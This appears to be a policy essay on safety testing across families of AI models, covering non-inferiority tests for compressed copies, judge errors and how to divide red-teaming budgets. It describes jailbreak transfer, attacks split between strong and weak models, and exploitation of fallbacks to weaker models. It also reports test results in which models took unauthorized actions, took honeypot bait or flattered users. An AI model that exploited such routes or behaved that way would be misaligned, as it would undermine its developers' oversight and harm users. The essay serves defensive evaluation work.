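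Thresholds also protect small developers from work that would bring little benefit. A university group that fine-tunes an 8-billion-weight model to summarize court records shouldn't need a biosecurity team. California adds its revenue test for a similar reason. The California State Assembly lists lighter reports for developers with revenue below $500 million among legislators' changes to the bill.

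Compute works best as a first filter, with a capability test to catch the models it misses. The EU already has both, although a small model is designated only if the Commission notices that it is unusually capable. California has only the compute filter, but its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Kaplan's figures are a strong reason to recommend one.

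## How many tests show that a version is no less safe?

A large enough test can show that one version of a model is at most slightly less safe than another, but no finite test can show that the two are exactly equally safe. For a model that gives 95% safe answers, ruling out a drop of 2 percentage points takes about 1,470 prompts per version. About 770 prompts are enough if both versions answer the same ones and their results differ on 5% of them.

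### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose a developer gives 100 harmful requests to a model and another 100 to its compressed copy. The original handles 95 safely and the copy 90. The copy fails twice as often, but the difference isn't statistically significant, because two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in safe responses runs from −2 to 12 percentage points, so the copy could be slightly safer or much less safe.

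A smaller test is more likely to find no statistically significant difference. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* makes this point about medical trials, where having fewer participants produces more non-significant results without making the treatments any more alike. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner recommend asking instead whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter.

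For a compressed copy, the developer mainly needs to rule out a loss of safety, which calls for a non-inferiority test. The developer chooses a margin *m*, the largest acceptable drop, before running the test. The copy passes only if

measured drop + 1.645 × standard error < *m*

Using 1.645 gives a copy that is worse by the full margin at most a 5% chance of passing. Under this rule, a copy usually fails if the test is too small, so a developer gains nothing by testing less.

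Choosing the margin takes judgment. The European Medicines Agency expects drug companies to justify theirs on both clinical and statistical grounds, and gives no rule that fits every case. For a model that is 95% safe, a margin of two percentage points allows unsafe answers to rise from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase. For a model that is 99.5% safe, the same margin would allow them to rise from 0.5% to 2.5%, which is five times as many. The margin should therefore be much smaller for severe harms.

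### Calculating the number of prompts

If each version gets its own random set of prompts, the number needed per version is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the share of safe answers and 0.842 gives an equally safe copy an 80% chance of passing. With *p* at 0.95 and *m* at 0.02, this comes to about 1,470.

If both versions answer the same prompts, the formula uses *d*, the share of prompts on which their verdicts differ:

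*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

If *d* is 0.05, the developer needs about 770 pairs of answers. Pairing helps because the two versions tend to fail on the same difficult prompts. If their failures were unrelated, their verdicts would differ on 9.5% of prompts (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and pairing would not reduce the number of answers needed.

Small changes in the requirements can be expensive:

| Change to the paired example | Pairs needed |
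|---|---|
| None | 770 |
| Verdicts differ on 2% of prompts | 310 |
| One-sided error of 2.5%, as is usual in drug trials | 980 |
| Rule out a 2-point change in either direction | 1,070 |
| Margin of 1 point | 3,090 |
| The copy really is 1 point worse | 3,090 |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the paired formula to calculate how many questions different benchmarks need. At a 2-point margin, a typical compressed model needs 2,164 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only 749 from GPQA, which is harder. GPQA needs fewer because compression changes fewer of its results, and this affects the sample size more than difficulty does. Singh's figures are too low for his purpose, which is to rule out a difference in either direction. At these sample sizes, an equivalent model would pass only about 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

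His rates also come from accuracy tests. Safety verdicts may change at a different rate, so a developer should run a small pilot to measure it.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model and its copy each answer the same 1,000 prompts, and both give 95% safe answers.

| | Copy safe | Copy unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Original safe** | 925 | 25 |
| **Original unsafe** | 25 | 25 |

The averages are identical, but the copy fails on 25 prompts that the original handled safely. If those prompts all concern one subject, such as self-harm, the copy may be much worse for some users. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison would reveal this.

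Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called such changes flips. They compared six quantization schemes with the original models on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. One 8-bit scheme produced hardly any flips. Rath and Maliakkal cite the range as 5–13.6%, but 5% is the level at which Dutta and colleagues call flipping significant, not the lowest rate they found.

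Errors introduced by compression can correct as many answers as they spoil because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers are more often chosen by a narrow margin. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 50 quantized models, using 13 sets of questions about bias. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased even when the overall bias score hadn't changed significantly. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The effects also differed widely between groups, with one quantized model giving 18.6% more biased responses about men and another giving 14.1% fewer about short people.

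Flips alone don't show that a copy is worse, because some occur without any compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its results flipped. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. One 8-bit copy flipped 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy, while another 8-bit setting flipped 9.0% and lost a statistically significant 0.8 points. A developer should therefore run the original twice to measure how often its own results flip, then check whether the copy's flips go mostly in one direction.

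The paired test does this. Suppose verdicts differ on 39 of 773 prompts, with 22 changing for the worse and 17 for the better:

drop = (22 − 17) / 773 = 0.65 points

standard error ≈ √39 / 773 = 0.81 points

upper bound = 0.65 + 1.645 × 0.81 = 1.98 points

The copy just passes at a 2-point margin. With 23 changes for the worse and 16 for the better, the bound would be 2.23 points and the copy would fail, although an ordinary test would still find no significant difference.

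Kübler and colleagues suggest saving work by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. In one large benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions never flipped when they ran the original model ten times with some added randomness. This shortcut is riskier for safety testing because it could drop prompts that the original model always refuses, where a new failure matters most. In their 4-bit test, about one flip in seven came from questions they would have dropped.

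Averaging across models can also hide changes in individual models, so a pooled result can't establish that any particular model is unaffected. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models in three harnesses, with a margin of 2 points in either direction. Two of the harnesses lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. On a test of whether models flatter users, the third harness, which split each task into parts for several workers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

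### Rare failures and determined attackers

When a test finds no failures at all, the standard error comes out as zero and the method above breaks down. A simpler calculation gives an upper limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a version that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Two versions that each pass 300 trials could also have very different failure rates, such as 0.01% and 0.9%.

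The rule applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker looks for the rare wording that works and reuses it, rather than choosing requests at random. A universal jailbreak, like those the UK AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.6, could make a model fail on most of the 300 requests it had just passed. To compare two versions' resistance to attack, a developer therefore has to measure how often a determined search succeeds against each.

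### When the judge makes mistakes

Automated judges usually decide which answers count as safe. If a judge makes the same kinds of errors on both versions, it tends to understate the gap between them. Suppose it catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by 0.80 − 0.05, so a real drop of 2 points will be measured as 1.5.

Errors that depend on the version are worse, because they can hide a drop completely:

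| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really unsafe | 5% | 7% |
| Unsafe answers the judge catches | 80% | 55% |
| Safe answers the judge flags | 5% | 5% |
| **Unsafe answers reported** | 8.75% | 8.5% |

The copy is 2 points worse but looks slightly better, and more prompts would make this wrong result look more certain. Such an error could occur if compression changes how a model phrases its answers. Kaya's judge, for example, missed many replies that the length limit cut off just as they began to comply.

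Hua and colleagues' flip rate of 21% is uncertain for a similar reason. It comes from a set of conversations graded by Llama Guard 3, an automated judge. A graduate student checked the judge on three other sets and agreed with only 64% of the changes it reported, and with 40–55% on some kinds of question. The student agreed with 88% of the judge's reports of no change. The true flip rate could be well below 21%, but nobody checked the judge on the set that produced that figure.

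The developer should also keep the judge unchanged. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that quantizing a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, although its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points. Someone who graded the original model with one version of this judge and the compressed model with the other would see many flips that came from the judge.

Simple scoring rules can distort test results more than compression does. Singh changed the rule that picks out a model's final answer to mathematics problems, and the model's score on the same output rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Gringras found that detecting refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

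The best protection is for people to label a random sample of answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them. They should also check the prompts on which the versions got different verdicts, since the result of the paired test depends on them.

### Many versions and repeated answers

A developer with many versions has many chances to get a lucky result. Suppose that 20 compressed copies are each worse than the original by the full margin. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

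1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer can allow each copy a 0.25% chance of error, which raises the requirement from 770 pairs to about 1,660. A developer who will release the copies only if all 20 pass doesn't need this correction, but some copies may well fail by bad luck even if all 20 are as safe as the original.

Such corrections can change the outcome. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared popular 4-bit copies with higher-precision versions on 542 programming tasks, with a margin of 3 points. After correction for testing several sizes, the copy with 3 billion weights passed easily, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion narrowly missed the 5% standard. In Hua and colleagues' study, correction reduced the share of significant changes in bias from 17.8% to 11.4%. Rath and Maliakkal's pruning results are much less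 likely to be luck, since 141 of their 180 comparisons were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about nine.

Checking the results too often causes the same problem. A developer who checks after every hundred prompts and stops as soon as the copy passes has given it several chances to pass. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends fixing the main test and its budget in advance, or adjusting for the repeated checks.

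Asking the same prompt several times helps less than asking new ones. If a developer collects *k* answers to each prompt, and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then

equivalent independent answers = total answers / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, five answers to each of 300 prompts (1,500 in all) carry only as much information about the average as 500 independent answers. Repeating prompts is still useful for finding those on which the model fails occasionally, because an attacker can try them again.

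### Attacks tuned to the flagship

All these calculations assume that the prompts test both versions fairly, but attacks developed against the flagship don't. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 attacks on a flagship and 50 work. The team then tries those 50 on a smaller sibling and 20 work. The sibling seems safer, but 60 of the 950 attacks that failed on the flagship might have worked on the sibling, bringing its total to 80, compared with the flagship's 50.

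A larger collection of attacks selected in the same way wouldn't fix this. Testers need to search equally hard for attacks on each version, then try every attack they find on both versions.

### What should a system card print?

Developers seldom publish enough for readers to check a claim that two versions are equivalent. Singh examined 16 such claims about compressed models from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated a margin in advance or included question-by-question results for the tests behind the claim. The claims may still be true, and 10 of the 11 he could assess were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin, according to his somewhat lenient formula.

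He proposes that developers state a margin, run the paired test, report flips as well as averages, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the individual results. A safety claim needs a few more details:

| What to print | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| The margin, the reason for it and the date the developer set it | Whether the developer chose it to fit the result |
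| The exact weights, precision, settings and filters of both versions | Whether the results apply to the versions on sale |
| Where the prompts came from, and which model any attacks targeted | Whether the test favored one version |
| How many prompts both versions passed, only one passed, or both failed | The paired test itself |
| The judge's error rates on each version, measured against human labels | Whether the judge hid or created a difference |
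| The number of versions and tests compared | Whether a pass could be luck |
| The effort and success rate of a separate attack search on each version | Whether the versions resist attackers equally well |

Most of this information wouldn't help an attacker. A developer can keep dangerous prompts secret and still publish the four counts of paired results, or a list of verdicts by prompt number.

A card could also print the smallest margin that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. Readers could then compare that margin with the one they consider acceptable. For example, if two versions both scored 71% on a test of 65 prompts, which appears to be the size of OpenAI's gore test, an unpaired comparison couldn't rule out a drop of up to 13 points.

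## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

A developer should give every version a common test that uses little of the budget, spend most of its expert time on the versions that could do the most harm, and keep some of that time for trying new attacks on the others. How much to keep depends mainly on how much testing one version also helps protect the others. Developers can and should estimate this before dividing the budget.

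### Concentrate or spread?

There is most reason to spend expert time on the flagship, because it can usually do the most damage. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra built working attacks for up to 31.5% of a set of recently disclosed software flaws, compared with 5.5% for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and none for Luna. A jailbreak of Astra would be far more useful to a criminal than a jailbreak of Luna.

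Skilled testers are also scarce, and they improve with practice. OpenAI writes that many of its red teamers build up knowledge and techniques over successive launches. Dividing such a team among three models makes each search shallower. If the team concentrates on one model instead, repairs to monitors that all three share still protect the other two.

The first reason to spread the budget across versions is that a cheaper version may have more users than the flagship. Suppose the flagship answers 1 million requests a day and mishandles one in 10,000, while a cheaper version answers 20 million and mishandles one in 5,000. The flagship then fails 100 times a day and the cheaper version 4,000 times.

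Versions also fail in different ways. In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 59.6% of cases, compared with 19.7% for Luna. In another OpenAI test, models working on a browsing task could come across a message board where other agents appeared to be talking. After finding the board, Astra and Luna never took a specified unauthorized action, but GPT-6 Sol did in 11% of cases, which a team that tested only the flagship would have missed.

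The last argument for spreading the budget across versions is that attackers can pick the weakest version instead of the one the developer tested most. Sometimes the product directs them to another model.

### Why the family needs testing as a system

When safeguards delay a GPT-5.6 request to run extra checks, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may offer to retry it with a faster model. According to an OpenAI help page, that model is GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't use these checks. Luna also has fewer published tests than Sol. Switching is optional, and OpenAI's usage policies and other safeguards still apply.

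An account that sends many risky requests can face the extra checks on every request it sends to Sol or Terra, including those unrelated to biology or hacking. The accounts that worry OpenAI most may therefore see the offer to switch to Luna most often.

The retry option makes sense because Sol's filters stop some legitimate work, and Luna can answer those users while offering less to an attacker. Luna's refusals also seem about as reliable as Sol's. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that Luna responded safely to 94.6% of the most severe biology requests and Sol to 94.3%. But separate scores don't show what an attacker can get by trying both models.

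Suppose that Sol, with all its safeguards, stops 98% of a set of dangerous requests and Luna stops 90%. Someone who tries every request on both models will succeed with between 10% and 12% of them, depending on how many requests get through both. Even a perfect Sol would only lower this to 10%, so more work on Sol alone would achieve very little. Luna's answers may be less useful to the attacker, so testers should grade how much help an answer gives as well as count refusals.

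In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that attackers can also divide a task between models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model and the openly harmful parts to a weaker one that refuses less. Testers who send each complete request to one model at a time will not find these attacks.

Anthropic's products switch models automatically by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and that the conversation then stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Fable 5's flagged requests go to Opus 5 because it can't help a malicious user as much. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends partly on tests of Opus 5.

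Fallbacks can also confuse a tester. Customers who use Anthropic's API can set up a chain of models, and according to an Anthropic billing guide, a refusal then means every model in the chain refused. Anyone who counted those refusals as Fable's would be measuring the whole chain rather than Fable alone.

To test a model family as a system, a red team should start where a user starts, accept every retry and fallback offered, and record the most harmful answer any model gives.

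### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how much the best split can vary. All the numbers in it are invented. A developer has 1,000 hours of expert red teaming for three versions. Each version has a risk weight that combines how much harm it could do with how many people use it: 50 for the flagship, 20 for a middle model and 5 for a small one. Testers find problems quickly at first and then more slowly, so after *t* hours on a version with weight *w*,

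undetected risk = *w* × *e*^(−*kt*)

If *k* is 0.005 per hour, the first 100 hours of testing remove about 39% of a version's risk, and the next 100 remove about 39% of what is left.

If work on one version doesn't reduce the risk in the others, each hour should go to the version with the most risk remaining. The first 183 hours go to the flagship, which brings its risk down to 20, level with the middle model. The time is then split between those two until each is down to 5, at 738 hours, and after that among all three models. In total, the flagship gets about 548 hours, the middle model 365 and the small model 87, which leaves 9.7 units of risk. If all 1,000 hours go to the flagship, 25.3 units remain, nearly all of them in the two untested models.

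The answer changes if the models share weaknesses and repairs, so that each hour of testing on the flagship is also worth half an hour on each of the other models. Spending the whole budget on the flagship then leaves 2.4 units, compared with 4.9 for the earlier split.

| Carry-over rate (value of a flagship hour to each sibling, in hours) | Risk with all hours on the flagship | Risk with 548, 365 and 87 hours | Best split | Risk with the best split |
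|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3 | 9.7 | 548, 365, 87 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 8.1 | 619, 329, 52 | 7.9 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 749, 251, 0 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 937, 63, 0 | 2.3 |

The flagship-only plan outperforms the original split above a carry-over rate of about 0.29, so a developer should measure the rate before committing most of its testing hours.

A developer that doesn't know the rate should lean toward splitting, because wrongly concentrating on the flagship adds more risk than wrongly splitting. If nothing carries over, concentrating leaves 15.6 more units of risk than the split would, while if the rate is 0.5, the split leaves only 2.5 more than concentrating would.

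The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With fewer than 183 hours, this developer should spend them all on the flagship, even if nothing carries over. If problems were harder to find, with *k* a tenth as large, the middle model would get no time until the flagship had received about 1,830 hours.

The calculation assumes that the developer fixes everything its testers find and that all three versions are equally easy to test. It also depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgment. With no carry-over, raising the small model's weight from 5 to 20 would increase its share from 87 hours to 272. A retry button that sends blocked requests to the small model is a good reason for such an increase.

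A developer would do better to divide testing among the versions separately for each risk. The flagship may need most of the time of experts in pathogens or hacking, while a cheap chat model with millions of users could need the most attention from people who study self-harm conversations.

### How well do attacks transfer?

Studies of jailbreaks offer some evidence on carry-over. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 attacks, and collected ten answers to each attack from every model. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). An attack's strength on one model was its average score over the ten answers. It counted as a success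 on another model if the most harmful of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

They also measured how similar the models were without using harmful text, by giving every model the same 10,000 ordinary prompts and checking whether two models' internal signals placed the same prompts close together. In every highly similar pair, an attack's strength on one model was a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Results for less similar pairs were unpredictable, and some of those pairs still shared weaknesses. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion weights.

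This could save developers a lot of work. They have the weights of all their own models, so they can easily run the similarity test and start with separate attack searches on the least similar siblings. But the study shows only how well testers can predict which known attacks will work on a sibling, not how many other attacks on it remain undiscovered.

Angell and colleagues also trained student models only on the answers that teacher models from other families gave to harmless requests. After this training, attacks developed on the students worked better on the teachers. A developer that discovers a strong attack on a distilled version should therefore try it on the original too. An outsider could also use a distilled copy to practice attacking a hosted model.

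Attacks transfer less well between different companies' models, but the effect is still substantial. *JailBound* (2026) tuned attacks on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, then tried them unchanged on other models. They succeeded about 21% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and much more often against several open models from outside the Qwen family. Claude's filters, size or safety training could each explain its lower rate. Sibling models with the same filters and similar training may well share more weaknesses than models from different companies do, but a developer would have to check.

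A high transfer rate doesn't guarantee a high carry-over rate. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 attacks, 50 worked on the flagship and 20 of those also worked on the sibling, a transfer rate of 40%. But 80 of the 1,000 worked on the sibling, so the search on the flagship found only a quarter of them, a carry-over rate of 25%. The carry-over rate is more useful for dividing a budget.

A developer could estimate it with a pilot. Two equally skilled teams spend the same number of hours, one on the flagship and one on the sibling, without sharing results. They then try all their successful attacks on the sibling:

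carry-over rate ≈ (flagship team's attacks that work on the sibling) / (sibling team's attacks that work on the sibling)

If the counts are 6 and 20, the estimate is 0.3. But with so few attacks, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.12 to 0.75. Splitting the budget is better at some rates in that range, and concentrating it is better at others. The developer should therefore keep both kinds of search going for a while and update the estimate as results come in. It should also leave out of the estimate any attack whose repair works only on the flagship.

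*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives another reason not to expect too much from pilot tests. It used 100 to 1,000 queries from each of two attacker models, one cheap and one expensive, to forecast which would find the worst request with a much larger budget. The forecast picked the right attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the attacker that won more often. Many of the wrong choices made little difference, because the two attackers would have done about equally well.

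### A procedure for dividing the work

A developer can plan with even a rough carry-over rate if it also checks for what the plan might miss. It can do this in five steps, roughly in order of cost, though the last step has to wait until the product is nearly ready.

| Step | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same paired test on every version | Computing time and some human checks of the judge | Rare failures, long tasks and attackers who adapt |
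| Replay the flagship's successful attacks on every version | Computing time, and staff time to adapt attacks that nearly work | Weaknesses that only the sibling has |
| Test a version more deeply when a trigger applies | Expert time that is hard to schedule in advance | Problems that none of the triggers measures |
| Red-team a random sample of versions from scratch | Expert time on versions that may turn out to be fine | Problems in versions outside the sample |
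| Test each version as users get it, including retries | Access to the full product, and new tests whenever the filters change | Weaknesses in a model that its filters hide |

**The common test** should cover every version, however small the change. *AI Assurance* (2026), which sets out a testing strategy for businesses, advises rerunning every prompt when a company adopts a new model or adds a fallback, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions. Testing the nine sets of weights in the earlier family of 54 configurations, with about 770 prompts each, would require roughly 7,000 answers, a small automated job.

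Developers can save more by skipping prompts that every version seems to pass. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) used 70 test scenarios, 24 of which never produced a failure. Testing all 70 equally used about 34% of the budget on those 24. Methods that moved effort toward the scenarios with failures used only about 2–5% of the budget on the 24 when it was 200 runs or fewer, but about 22% when it was 700 runs. Skipping prompts has the same drawback as Kübler and colleagues' shortcut, so each version should complete the full test once before its developer skips anything.

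**Replaying attacks** on a new generation of a model is already normal. OpenAI uses regression tests to check that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and a developer can run the same jailbreaks on every sibling model. If there are too many to run, the order matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies which attack to try next from a fixed library when attempts are limited, and it counts the resources used to choose each attack as well as those used to run it. Angell and colleagues' results suggest starting with the attacks that were strongest on the most similar model.

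**Triggers** determine which versions get more than these cheap tests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several that a regulator could use for modified models, and each has a weakness. A rule based on dangerous training data, such as data about biological weapons, misses changes other than fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning is easy to measure but, like the EU's one-third rule, is a poor guide to risk. A gain in capability is a better guide, but finding it requires testing the modified model.

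A developer should therefore use several triggers, any one of which starts a deeper test. Sensible triggers include a drop in safety larger than the margin, a replayed attack that works, a capability score above the flagship's, lighter safeguards, and training on a dangerous subject. For quantized copies, the developer could add Kadadekar's screen for changes in the wording of refusals.

GPT-6 Luna shows how a trigger can work. OpenAI didn't run the Critical-level biology tests on Luna because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High-level tests. This is a clear rule that outsiders can check. But easier tests may not rank models correctly on harder ones. The middle model, GPT-6 Sol, scored slightly higher than the flagship, Astra, on two of the four Critical tasks, with 0.534 against 0.528 for predicting how well virus shells will package DNA and 0.463 against 0.45 for a task about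 how coronaviruses enter cells. These gaps are tiny and every score was below its threshold, so the rule probably did no harm in Luna's case. Still, the virus-shell task would have been worth running on Luna, as on GPT-5.6 Terra.

**Fresh red teaming of a random sample** checks whether the cheaper steps are working. The choice should be random so that the developer can't favor versions it expects to do well, although popular versions could have a higher chance of selection. Suppose that 4 of 20 versions have a serious weakness that the earlier steps missed, and that red teamers would find it in any of those four. If they examine five versions, the chance that they discover the problem is

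1 − (16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16) ≈ 72%

If only one version has the weakness, the chance of finding it falls to 25%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a general failure in the process, but it can't show that the versions outside the sample are safe. When the red team finds a problem, the developer should check all the other versions for it.

**Testing what users get** means testing with the released product's precision, settings, filters and access rules, which can greatly change the results. The Next Web reports an OpenAI measure of how often models complete advanced hacking requests, such as chaining several exploits together. The specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% for users in one of OpenAI's trusted-access programs and 1.5% with its standard safeguards. A result for Sol with standard safeguards therefore can't be used to judge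 GPT-5.6-Cyber.

These results can also go out of date when no model has changed. In August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. Fable now answered many of the questions that had gone to Opus 5, so a test of the old arrangement no longer described the product. The developer should also keep running the common test without filters, because a filter can hide damage to the model until an attacker gets past it.

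### How other industries treat modified products

Medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with the device. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, a planned change such as retraining then needs no new application if the manufacturer follows the agreed procedure and the result meets criteria set in advance. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, retraining a high-risk AI system counts as a substantial modification only if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment.

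An AI developer could adopt this idea for its model families by stating, before it releases the flagship, which tests a later 4-bit copy or fine-tuned version must pass and by what margin. It could then release such versions quickly, and it couldn't choose the criteria to fit the results. A change that the plan didn't foresee would still need a full review.

A drug company that has tested one strength of a tablet in people can sometimes skip human trials of the other strengths, which closely resembles testing only the flagship model. Under US rules, the tablets must contain their ingredients in similar proportions and pass a suitable laboratory test, such as one that measures how they dissolve. This works because chemists understand well how dose and formulation affect absorption. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a model's size affects its behavior, so a developer needs more direct evidence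 before skipping a test.

A small change can be dangerous because of how it interacts with everything around it, and a review that concentrates on the changes can miss this. Boeing, for example, got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to an existing design, and under US rules, parts of an aircraft that a change doesn't affect often only have to meet older requirements. The MAX had new flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A developer should test a quantized and fine-tuned model as a finished product for the same reason.

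### Objections about cost and delay

Small developers have the strongest complaint, because a volunteer who shares a compressed model online has no red team, and a five-step procedure designed for OpenAI would probably stop many useful projects. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more realistic minimum. After any fine-tuning, the developer should spot-check the most important safety scenarios, even if the change seems minor, and state which parts of the original safety document are still valid.

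Even a very small spot check can catch the worst cases. Fifty harmful prompts would easily reveal a collapse like the 68-point drop in refusals in one of Kadadekar's copies, but would be far too few to detect a 2-point drop. The original developer can help by publishing a set of test prompts with its own model's results, so that the volunteer has to run only the new version. But public prompts can end up in training data, which would make good results less informative.

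Larger companies are more likely to object to the delay from extra testing. Waiting can also be less safe, because users keep the old model in the meantime. In a simulation of more than 50,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 36% fewer flags for serious misaligned behavior with GPT-6 Sol than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Several more weeks of testing would have left users with the model that was flagged more often.

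A company that hosts its models can reduce the delay by running the common test, the replay and any triggered tests before release, then red-teaming its random sample afterwards. If red-teaming reveals a serious problem, the company can strengthen the filters or withdraw the version. A developer that publishes weights can't recall them, so it has to do the expensive work before release, including worst-case fine-tuning if the model is capable enough to be dangerous.

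Developers also don't have to rebuild their tests for every release. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that they can often reuse the tasks, the scoring rules and the evidence about unchanged parts of a system. Claims about a model's answers need new evidence once the model has changed materially, and the amount should depend on the stakes and on how well the developer understands the change. The paper argues that if new versions arrive too quickly for even that much testing, the proposed use may be impractical, and that rapid releases don't make an older model's results apply to a newer one.
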